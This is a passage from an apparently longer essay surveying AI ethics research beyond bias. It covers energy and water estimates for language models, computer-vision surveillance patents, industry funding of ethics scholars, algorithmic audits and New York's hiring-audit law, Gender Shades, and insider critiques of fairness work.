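Research on the energy use of language models began with training, the computation that creates a model. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues measured the power computer chips drew while training several models. They multiplied this by the training time, added data center overhead and converted the result into carbon emissions using the average emissions from American electricity. Their most famous figure was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes.

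The 284-tonne estimate was for an unusual project, in which software searched through thousands of model designs. Training BERT, a widely used language model of the time, produced about 0.65 tonnes. In 2021 a team led by David Patterson of Google calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for the search as Google had run it. By then, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had repeated the estimate.

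As more people used AI, researchers turned to inference, the running of a finished model. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) explains that each query uses little energy but that ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion a day by July 2025. At FAccT in 2024, Strubell, Sasha Luccioni and Yacine Jernite published energy measurements for ten tasks. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, adjusted their results to include data center overhead. In the adjusted figures, sorting a text into a category took 0.0023 watt-hours (Wh), and writing a caption for an image took about thirty times as much.

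### Why estimates of energy per prompt differ

Suppose the machines assigned to a model draw an average power *P* for a time *t* and answer *n* prompts. The energy per prompt is *P* × *t* × *U* / *n*, where *U* is the data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. *U* averages 1.09 for Google's data centers, so cooling and other overhead add 9% to the computers' energy use.

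Researchers disagree about what to include in *P*. Some count only the specialized chips that run the model, while others add the rest of the server and the spare machines kept ready for busy periods. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues counted all of these for Google's Gemini assistant and got 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. Counting only the active chips would have given 0.10 Wh.

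The number of prompts a machine handles at once matters just as much. Large services process many together and share the energy among them, but some laboratory tests run one at a time. Elsworth and colleagues compare two measurements of the same Llama model, one about 0.28 Wh per prompt and the other about 1.7 Wh, a sixfold difference.

Energy estimates also differ because of assumptions about hardware and answer length. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated about 0.3 Wh, assuming newer chips and a more efficient model. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave an average of 0.34 Wh that year but did not explain what it included.

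Bahi collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. For ordinary chat, five independent estimates then agreed to within a factor of 1.8, so the early figure of 3 Wh is far too high for a short answer today. Other tasks use much more:

| Task | Energy | Equivalent in short chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 4 |
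| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 14 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 365 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 441 |

The figures at the bottom of the table are less certain than the first. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modeling study, and two analysts derived the estimates for coding agents from the amount of text processed. All the figures exclude training and hardware manufacturing. Google's median describes a typical prompt and is a poor guide to total energy use, because a few long tasks can use more energy than hundreds of short ones.

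Estimates of water use vary even more. Google reports 0.26 milliliters for a median prompt, which covers cooling at its data centers but not the water that power stations use. Academic researchers estimated 10 to 50 milliliters for a response from GPT-3, an older model. The French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters for a response of about a page, based on a study of the model's whole life cycle.

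### How much it adds up to

In an October 2025 post called "The AI water issue is fake," the writer Andy Masley argued that public alarm about AI's water use was misplaced. He wrote that American data centers of all kinds consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the national total. He calculated that AI's share equaled the water footprint of 25,000 Americans and might reach that of 250,000 by 2030.

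The electricity figures for chatbots support a similar argument. At 0.34 Wh each, 2.5 billion queries a day use about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is less than a thousandth of the 415 TWh that the world's data centers used in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, so people probably don't need to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question.

National averages can hide local problems, since a data center in a dry region competes with its neighbors for water. Agents could also increase electricity use. Bahi estimates that if a billion people each gave a coding agent one task a day, the agents would need about 6 gigawatts on average, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use 945 TWh in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024, though not all of that will be for AI.

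Masley's argument gives safety writers a reason to rank water use low among AI's harms, but not to leave environmental research out of their descriptions of AI ethics. The post's title suggests that many people already associate criticism of AI with environmental damage.

It is harder to say how much of this research belongs to AI ethics. Of Bahi's 13 sources, only the study by Luccioni and colleagues appeared at FAccT or AIES. The rest include journalism, company reports and engineering papers, and few of the Google engineers who measure electricity use would call themselves ethics scholars. Counting all such work as AI ethics would exaggerate the size of the field, but counting only conference papers would leave out most of the evidence that ethics scholars use. Bahi's database also has no figures for bias research, so it can't show how the two bodies of research compare in size.

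### A test case: "Stochastic Parrots"

A safety writer might summarize *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as a paper about bias and offensive text. The table compares that summary with the main risks Bender, Gebru and their co-authors discussed.

| Risk | Argument | Does the summary cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | Training takes a lot of energy, and the people hit hardest by climate change benefit least from models built mainly for English | No |
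| Financial cost | Only rich institutions can afford to take part in the research | No |
| Unrepresentative data | Text from the internet gives too much weight to some groups and their views | Yes |
| Outdated data | A model can preserve ways of speaking that social movements have since changed | Partly |
| Undocumented data | Nobody can properly answer for a dataset too large to inspect | No |
| Misdirected research | The pursuit of higher test scores may draw effort away from the study of how machines could understand language | No |
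| False impression of meaning | Readers see intent in fluent text, which extremists could produce in bulk | No |
| Stereotypes and abuse | Models repeat prejudices and slurs from their training text | Yes |
| Mistranslation and leaks | Fluent mistakes can mislead people, and models can reveal private information | No |

Counting rows makes the summary look worse than it is, because the discussion of training data is one of the longest parts of the paper and deals largely with bias. But the summary would mislead a reader about the paper's recommendations, which are that researchers consider environmental and financial costs first, document their data and ask whether they need a larger model. The paper also criticizes a common filter, a list of forbidden words, because it can remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A reader who knew only the summary would probably expect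 the paper to recommend better filters.

In December 2020 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored newer work on the energy efficiency of large models and on ways to reduce bias. Dean later co-authored Google's 2025 study of energy per prompt. Even a leading critic of the paper treated its environmental argument as one that needed an answer.

The paper has no section on data workers or surveillance, so a safety writer could summarize it accurately and still leave out two of the five topics that ethics scholars say are missing.

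## Research on surveillance, corporate power and accountability

Research on surveillance and accountability is easier to confuse with bias research than studies of electricity use are, because it often examines the same products, such as face recognition and hiring software, and sometimes starts from the same error rates.

### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues investigated how much of this research ends up in surveillance technology. *Nature* published the final version in 2025. According to the 2023 preprint, they collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, and 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

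Six researchers closely read 100 of the more recent papers and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology captured.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, especially faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
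| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the same totals Nature Asia (2025) reported for the published version.

The team couldn't read all 23,000 patents, so they compiled a list of words that suggested surveillance. They checked each word in ten random patents and dropped unreliable words. "Store," for instance, can mean a shop, but in patents it often refers to computer memory. They counted any patent that contained at least one of the remaining words as a surveillance patent.

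Among papers that had led to patents, half of those from the 1990s had led to a surveillance patent, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers leading to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Much of the increase reflects growth in patenting, since the number of papers cited in patents of any kind grew by a factor of three and a half.

The pattern extended beyond a few specialists. At 74% of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers had led to surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, lists Microsoft as the top producer of such research, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

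Kalluri and colleagues also noticed that authors often refer to people as "objects." One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting."

These results depend on a broad definition of surveillance, which covers gathering or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people. A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could count as surveillance, as could one for tracking protesters. Patents don't always become products, and an inventor may cite a paper only as background. The study is good evidence that computer vision research, where it leads to patents, is mostly about people, but weaker evidence of how often police or employers use that research to watch them.

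The study doesn't use a bias metric, and a camera that tracked everyone with equal accuracy would still count as surveillance. Counts of FAccT and AIES papers don't include the study because its final version appeared in *Nature*. The researchers also acknowledge that Kalluri was partly supported by a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety research. That fellowship is at least one exception to Gebru's complaint that such donors spend their money on fears of an AI apocalypse.

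Other scholars study the people under surveillance. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, searched a collection of news reports for tools that monitor both workers and people subject to the criminal justice system. They found that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to watch employees and deter crime in mostly Black and low-income neighborhoods. Veriato, software designed to track productivity at work, had also monitored people on parole.

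Activists in Philadelphia raised concerns about both bias and surveillance. They told the researchers that they objected to spending money on technology "we know is racist" and to an "illusion of freedom while you are actually being watched." The study is preliminary and has three examples, so it can't show how common this overlap is.

### Who pays for AI ethics research

Some scholars of corporate power have investigated their own field's dependence on technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large companies.

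| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Professors who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI professors in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled them out. The share with company money is also uncertain, because 16 of the 49 professors with an ethics paper had unknown funding histories, and the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla included past jobs and support during graduate school, 32 of the 33 professors with known histories had a financial tie to one of the companies.

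Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that companies meant to influence anyone, and they didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars. They worry that people who spend years around these companies absorb the companies' view of ethics, in which fairness is a mathematical problem with a technical solution. If Abdalla and Abdalla are right, the narrowness that safety writers notice in AI ethics results partly from the corporate power those writers allegedly overlook.

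*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines in detail an audit of hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software tested job applicants and scored them on their similarity to an employer's successful staff. Researchers from Northeastern University and Pymetrics wrote the audit, which FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics paid the university team and set the limits of the audit. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

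The auditors tested the software against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on employment discrimination that treats a selection procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50 of every 100 men pass, at least 40 of every 100 women should pass. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited."

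Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. Employers already have more money and better lawyers than the applicants they reject, and a favorable audit gives them another defense against claims of discrimination.

The auditors had disclosed the funding and the restrictions, and they stated that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues don't show that any result was wrong, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed.

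Young and colleagues also criticize FAccT more generally. Technology companies sponsored the conference, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for such companies. Young and colleagues want computer scientists to create a public registry of research funding and FAccT to include many more activists. FAccT published this criticism, and in 2022 it began to publish more detailed funding disclosures. Corporate sponsorship evidently didn't keep the subject of corporate power out of the conference, though it may have had subtler effects.

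### What machine learning researchers value

Companies also have a growing presence in machine learning research. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The share of these papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

The team annotated more than 3,500 sentences, noting every quality the authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Only 15% connected the project to a social need. One paper discussed possible harm, and another briefly acknowledged that harm was possible.

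Birhane and her co-authors conclude that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that tend to centralize power. If a field rewards small gains in accuracy that take enormous amounts of computing, for example, the companies that own the computers have an advantage. But a more efficient method could also let a small university do what only Google could do before. Deciding which effect is stronger requires evidence about who uses the methods, which the wording of papers doesn't provide.

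The counts are more convincing than the conclusion about power, but they also have limits. When two people annotated the same paper, they agreed only moderately on its values (kappa of 0.45). The newest papers date from 2019, a year before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization, published *Artificial Power* in June 2025. The report argues that a few companies are using AI to gain power over workers and public institutions, and it proposes ways to resist. It is a poor guide to how much power AI companies have, because its evidence was chosen to support a campaign. It is better evidence that corporate power is a central concern for some people in AI ethics, a concern some safety researchers share.

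### What an algorithmic audit does

An algorithmic audit compares a system's behavior with what a law, a standard or the company's own promises lead people to expect. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit procedure that companies could use before releasing a product. Its co-authors include Gebru and Mitchell, who both worked at Google at the time.

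They illustrated it with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the other is a tool that screens families for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. The photo booth might annoy or exclude some customers. The screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.
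2. Mapping: they find out who built each part, interview the staff and list possible failures. The booth might not work for autistic people, or for people whose culture has different norms about smiling.
3. Collecting documents: they gather records of where the data came from and what the model is supposed to do. If records are missing, they can require the engineers to write them.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and compare its performance for different groups of people. They then rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
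5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and recommend what to do. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and let customers turn it on themselves. It might cancel the screening tool.

Bias metrics belong mainly to the testing stage. Raji and her co-authors warn that metrics "should not become aims and ends in themselves." The choice between more false alarms and more missed cases of abuse, for instance, depends on values. An auditor may also conclude that a company shouldn't build the product at all.

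The procedure's designers acknowledge that it has an obvious weakness, since the auditors work for the company they are auditing. In a later paper, *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of researchers whom Google dismissed after they criticized large language models. They are referring to the conflict over "Stochastic Parrots," in which Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, though Google maintains that Gebru resigned.

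The 2022 paper compares AI with fields with a longer history of audits, such as finance, food and health care. In every system that Raji, Xu and their co-authors examined, auditors had some way to obtain confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or read financial records. Outside investigators of AI products usually have no such right and can often do little more than give a product test cases and record its answers.

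Access is not enough if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as Pymetrics did. Raji, Xu and their colleagues therefore recommend clear standards, published results, and auditors who are chosen and paid independently of the company. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Their proposals concern institutions and would apply equally to audits of privacy, safety or bias.

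### New York's audit law

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. Employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor makes the same comparison as in the four-fifths rule, but the law doesn't set a minimum score.

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 FAccT paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the other 373 may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs didn't qualify, so the lack of a published audit doesn't prove that an employer broke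 the law.

The rules also don't specify whether an auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Some auditors have gone beyond the required calculation. The framework in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that a purely mathematical view of bias can't prevent discrimination.

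In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's business guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

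Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which found that New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

New York's experience gives little reason to think that an audit law changes employers' behavior when they can decide whether it applies to them and rarely face enforcement. That experience can't show what a well-enforced law would do. There is better evidence that companies respond when outsiders test their products and publish results that name the companies.

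### Gender Shades and the argument for a ban

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published such an audit, *Gender Shades*, at FAccT in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows how often each program was wrong.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
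|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy concealed the problem. Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

Most of *Gender Shades* measures bias, so a reader could miss that Buolamwini and Gebru also wanted companies to answer for what they sold. They tested products already on the market, named the companies selling them, and discussed police use of face recognition in their introduction.

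In a follow-up audit presented at AIES in 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested two programs that the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, their programs should have improved too, but they performed about as badly as the other three companies' programs had in 2018. Publicity therefore probably caused much of the change, though two companies are a small comparison group.

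Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying a person, and that police use face recognition for identification. The objection was fair, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found demographic differences in identification too. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than White men to be misidentified. According to Raji and colleagues, the institute had not measured such differences in its regular tests before *Gender Shades*.

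In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

Raji, Xu and their co-authors credit outside investigators with helping bring about voluntary moratoriums. The protests were a more immediate cause, and nobody can say exactly how much the audits contributed. But Microsoft had almost eliminated the gap in its gender classifier by 2019, so a poor score can't explain why it refused to sell face recognition to the police a year later. By then people were arguing about how police would use the technology, however accurate it was.

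Some scholars and activists had already concluded that better accuracy was the wrong goal. In a 2019 essay, the scholar Luke Stark called facial recognition "the plutonium of AI," meaning that it is too dangerous for all but a few tightly controlled uses. The same year, San Francisco banned the police and other city agencies from using it. Supporters of a ban point out that a system that recognizes everyone equally well is also better at tracking everyone, including people at a protest or a clinic.

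Clearview AI shows why high accuracy might not satisfy AI ethics researchers. The company sells face recognition to police and built its database from photos it took from the internet. It claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups," but Raji and her co-authors note that this did not address the legal complaints about how it had obtained the photos.

There are reasonable arguments against a ban. Face recognition can help police find suspects and missing children, and making it more accurate can protect innocent people from arrest where police still use it. Someone who prefers strict rules, such as a warrant requirement, could accept every number in *Gender Shades* and still oppose a ban. A bias metric helped start this dispute, which is about how much power the police should have.

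Much research on fairness does not go that far. The Pymetrics auditors only compared selection rates, and many papers on COMPAS were similarly narrow. Young and her co-authors say that FAccT papers often deal only with data and models. Companies have a reason to prefer such work. Raji, Xu and their colleagues cite critics who accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring company HireVue of focusing on fairness while neglecting problems that are harder to measure, such as privacy and misinformation.

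None of the topic counts separates papers that offer only a metric from papers like *Gender Shades*, so nobody knows how many there are of each.

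## Ethics guidelines and criticism from inside the field

Since at least 2019, ethics scholars have complained that their own field pays too much attention to fairness and too little to workers, the environment and power. Safety writers can cite these complaints as strong evidence against the charge of caricature, because they come from inside the field. Some rest on counts of what ethics guidelines contain, and others are arguments about how researchers think.

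### What the guidelines mention

Ethics guidelines are documents in which organizations set out principles for developing or using AI. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analyzed 84 of them and sorted their contents into eleven principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines using a list of 22 topics. It counted a topic only if the guideline spent at least a paragraph on it, except in very short documents.

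| Topic | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) |
| Fairness and justice | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 17 (77%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 16 (73%), combined with the common good and well-being |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 11 (50%), combined with inclusion and social cohesion |
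| Future of employment and worker rights | No separate category | 9 (41%) |
| Hidden costs, such as data labeling and energy | No separate category | 2 (9%) |

Fairness appears in about four out of five guidelines in both counts. The counts differ widely on sustainability because Hagendorff grouped it with the common good, which almost any organization will endorse.

Labor gets some attention in the guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines mostly mention solidarity in connection with jobs, and that public bodies often raise the labor market under justice. But a guideline can address truck drivers losing their jobs without mentioning the people who label pictures for driverless trucks. Only two of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed such hidden costs.

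Corporate power comes up even less often. Jobin and colleagues list no principle for it and cite just one document that recommends minimizing the concentration of power. None of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed corporate funding of AI research. Neither study has a category for offensive outputs, the other half of the alleged caricature.

Hagendorff noticed that the most popular topics were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. For example, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had already released software for finding or reducing bias, whereas data labelers' low wages have no technical fix.

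### Who writes the guidelines

Guidelines are weak evidence about scholarship because scholars wrote few of them. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, government agencies issued 18, and academic and research institutions issued nine. The rest came mainly from international bodies, nonprofits, and professional or industry associations.

Companies also have a motive to keep their principles short and easy to satisfy. Hagendorff argues that voluntary guidelines help them persuade lawmakers that no specific laws are necessary. The industry documents in that study covered 9.1 topics on average, and the academic ones 10.8. Hagendorff counted the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, as industry, and without its two very long documents the industry average falls below seven.

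One of the narrowest documents came from researchers in the machine learning workshop community that gave rise to FAccT. It covered five topics, and only OpenAI's charter covered fewer, with four. The four reports from the AI Now Institute covered between nine and 13.

Besides OpenAI's charter, these collections contain other documents connected to AI safety. Both collections include principles from the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, and a report on malicious uses of AI written partly by researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research center at Oxford. Omissions by safety organizations therefore make up a small part of any count of what these "ethics guidelines" leave out.

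Later analyses don't clearly show whether guidelines have become broader. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* describes a review of 200 documents published between 2014 and 2022. Transparency and security were again among the most common principles. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted references to seven principles in the European Union's ethics guidelines and its AI Act. Fairness accounted for 15% of the references and sustainability for 6%. Labor was not one of the seven principles.

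The most recent comparison, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), examines 13 international governance documents, six of them coded by hand. Labor and employment is a key theme of the recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and environmental protection is a key theme of UNESCO's. But the OECD text dates from 2019 and was among the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed, so its emphasis on labor is not new.

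Scholars can lose topics just as companies do. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 papers and found only five that listed the elements of responsible AI. All five lists included fairness, accountability and transparency, and one added sustainability and solidarity. The reviewers classified those two as parts of ethics but left them out of their own definition, in which ethical decisions are fair, accountable, unbiased and lawful. The review is poor evidence about the field's breadth, because its search required the word "privacy," but it shows how a broad list can become a narrow definition without anyone intending it.

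### Five traps in fairness research

The best-known criticism of fairness research, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), appeared at FAccT's second meeting. Computer scientists have a useful habit of simplifying problems by treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what lies outside it. But whether a decision is fair depends largely on things outside the box, such as who uses the system, what they do with its results and how the people affected can respond. Selbst and colleagues argue that when researchers leave these out, their technical remedies can be ineffective or even "dangerously misguided."

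They describe five traps. The examples in the table are invented and use the bank from the explanation of bias metrics.

| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Studying the software without the people and rules around it | The software's error rates are equal, but loan officers overrule it more often when it approves people from group B |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it wasn't designed for | Landlords use the bank's software to choose tenants |
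| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness | Rejected applicants want reasons and a chance to appeal, which equal error rates don't give them |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the place that adopts it | Loan officers stop interviewing applicants and rely on the score |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution is technical | The bank could help more people by offering smaller loans |

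According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the main remedy Selbst and colleagues propose is to think harder about where a technical solution belongs and when it would do more harm than good. Computer scientists could reply that no one can build anything without abstraction, and that crude numbers sometimes expose a harm nobody had noticed, as those in *Gender Shades* did. Selbst and colleagues don't rule out metrics, but they warn against relying on them alone.

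The criticism also applies beyond fairness. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) considers several subfields of AI research, including AI safety, and concludes that all of them risk falling into the formalism trap. A safety writer who uses Selbst and colleagues against AI ethics can therefore expect the same criticism.

By 2026 the complaint was common outside computer science. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares research in software engineering and the human sciences, found 20 human sciences articles that criticize fairness work for failing to deal with the complexity of social life. Seven articles argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, can't be made fair at all, which raises the question of whether anyone should develop them.

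### Fairness or power

Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, proposed asking instead how AI shifts power. Kalluri argues that "fair" and "good" are so elastic that people can apply them to any AI system. AI researchers mostly try to give accurate information to decision makers, such as the police or a bank. They do much less for the people the data describes, who need ways to investigate a system, contest it, influence it or even dismantle it. As an example of neglected work, Kalluri mentions Our Data Bodies, a group that helps people protect their personal data when they deal with housing and child-protection services in the United States.

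Researchers can't answer that question with a bias metric. But Kalluri was criticizing AI research in general, so the essay is only indirect evidence that AI ethics is narrow. Kalluri later led the study of surveillance patents, the kind of research proposed in the essay.

Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, took a similar position in an interview about her book *Atlas of AI*. Hao (2021) published the interview under the headline *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. Crawford stresses that AI is made from minerals and human labor. Yet both surveys of guidelines counted AI Now's reports, several of which she co-wrote, as AI ethics, the label the headline rejects.

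Hagendorff criticizes the field more directly. In the 2020 paper, Hagendorff objects to guidelines that treat AI systems as isolated objects for experts to improve. Hagendorff has since extended this criticism to AI ethics research, arguing that scholars take up whatever problems engineers already know how to solve and add philosophy to them, while neglecting data labelers, environmental damage and the animals used in experiments that inspire AI designs.

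One possible defense is that specialists in business, environmental and animal ethics already study these subjects. Hagendorff answers that the boundaries are not that firm, because AI ethics already deals with autonomous weapons rather than leaving them to military ethics. Still, the defense raises a problem for measuring the field, because if researchers count work on data labelers as business ethics, AI ethics will look narrow however much of that work exists.

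### What Munn means by "AI ethics"

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, has the title most likely to please a hostile reader. Munn gives three reasons why ethical principles fail:

- They are meaningless, because words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" are vague enough for a company to define as it likes.
- They are isolated, because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that mostly ignores it.
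- They are toothless, because nobody suffers a penalty for breaking them.

Munn cites an experiment in which researchers gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers. Showing some participants a professional code of ethics first made no detectable difference to their answers. In another study, people at five companies developing AI all agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work took no account of it.

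These are reasonable grounds to doubt that principles change behavior. A published reply to Munn accepts some of the criticism but argues that guidelines are still immature and that better ones could avoid many of the faults.

Munn, however, uses "ethics" in the narrow sense of a set of moral principles. The essay recommends two alternatives: broader work on justice and systems of oppression, and narrower work on accuracy and auditing. Examples of the narrower work include *Gender Shades* and the audit procedure by Raji and colleagues, both written by ethics scholars. The essay praises much of the field, so anyone who quotes its title as proof that the field is useless has misread it.

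Not all insiders want less measurement, since Munn's narrower alternative involves breaking ethics down into "measurable metrics and discrete goals." The critics also sometimes read one another uncharitably. Munn accuses Hagendorff of treating fairness and privacy as problems that engineers have solved, but Hagendorff mentioned technical fixes mainly to complain that guidelines favor problems that have such fixes.

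### Who does the research on bias

A newer criticism concerns who does the research. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, July 2026) analyzed 692 publications on AI bias. Researchers in the United States were first authors of 48.7% of them. Across the 52 countries with at least one first author, the Gini coefficient was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means every country produced the same number of papers and 1 means a single country produced them all.

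The American share was even higher, at 58.3%, in general research on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and tests that other researchers use. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, worry that these tests carry local assumptions. They had earlier found biases in a Nepali cultural setting that standard tests did not fully capture. They acknowledge that their databases favor English-language publications and that they have not shown that geographic concentration makes the tests less reliable elsewhere.

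The evidence of concentration is weaker for institutions and authors. The Gini coefficient for institutions was 0.59 when the team counted every author and 0.39 when they counted only first authors. The 337 American papers had 304 different first authors, although the team says that a small set of authors dominates the research. Citations are much more concentrated, with a median of 9 per paper and a mean of 93.5.

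None of this bears directly on whether AI ethics is mostly about bias, because Shrestha and colleagues searched for papers on bias. The second most cited paper they found, "Stochastic Parrots," with 5,297 citations, also covers energy use and the cost of taking part in research, two subjects that ethics scholars say outsiders overlook.

### Can safety writers quote the insiders?

A safety writer might argue that outsiders can't be guilty of caricature when they agree with ethics scholars who call their own field narrow. This argument has considerable merit. Hagendorff and the other critics know the literature, and they gain nothing by making their colleagues look bad to outsiders. Laufer, Birhane and their colleagues found some of the same gaps in their surveys of FAccT papers. A safety writer who says that AI ethics has given too much attention to fairness and too little to data labelers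 is repeating a view that scholars have published and defended.

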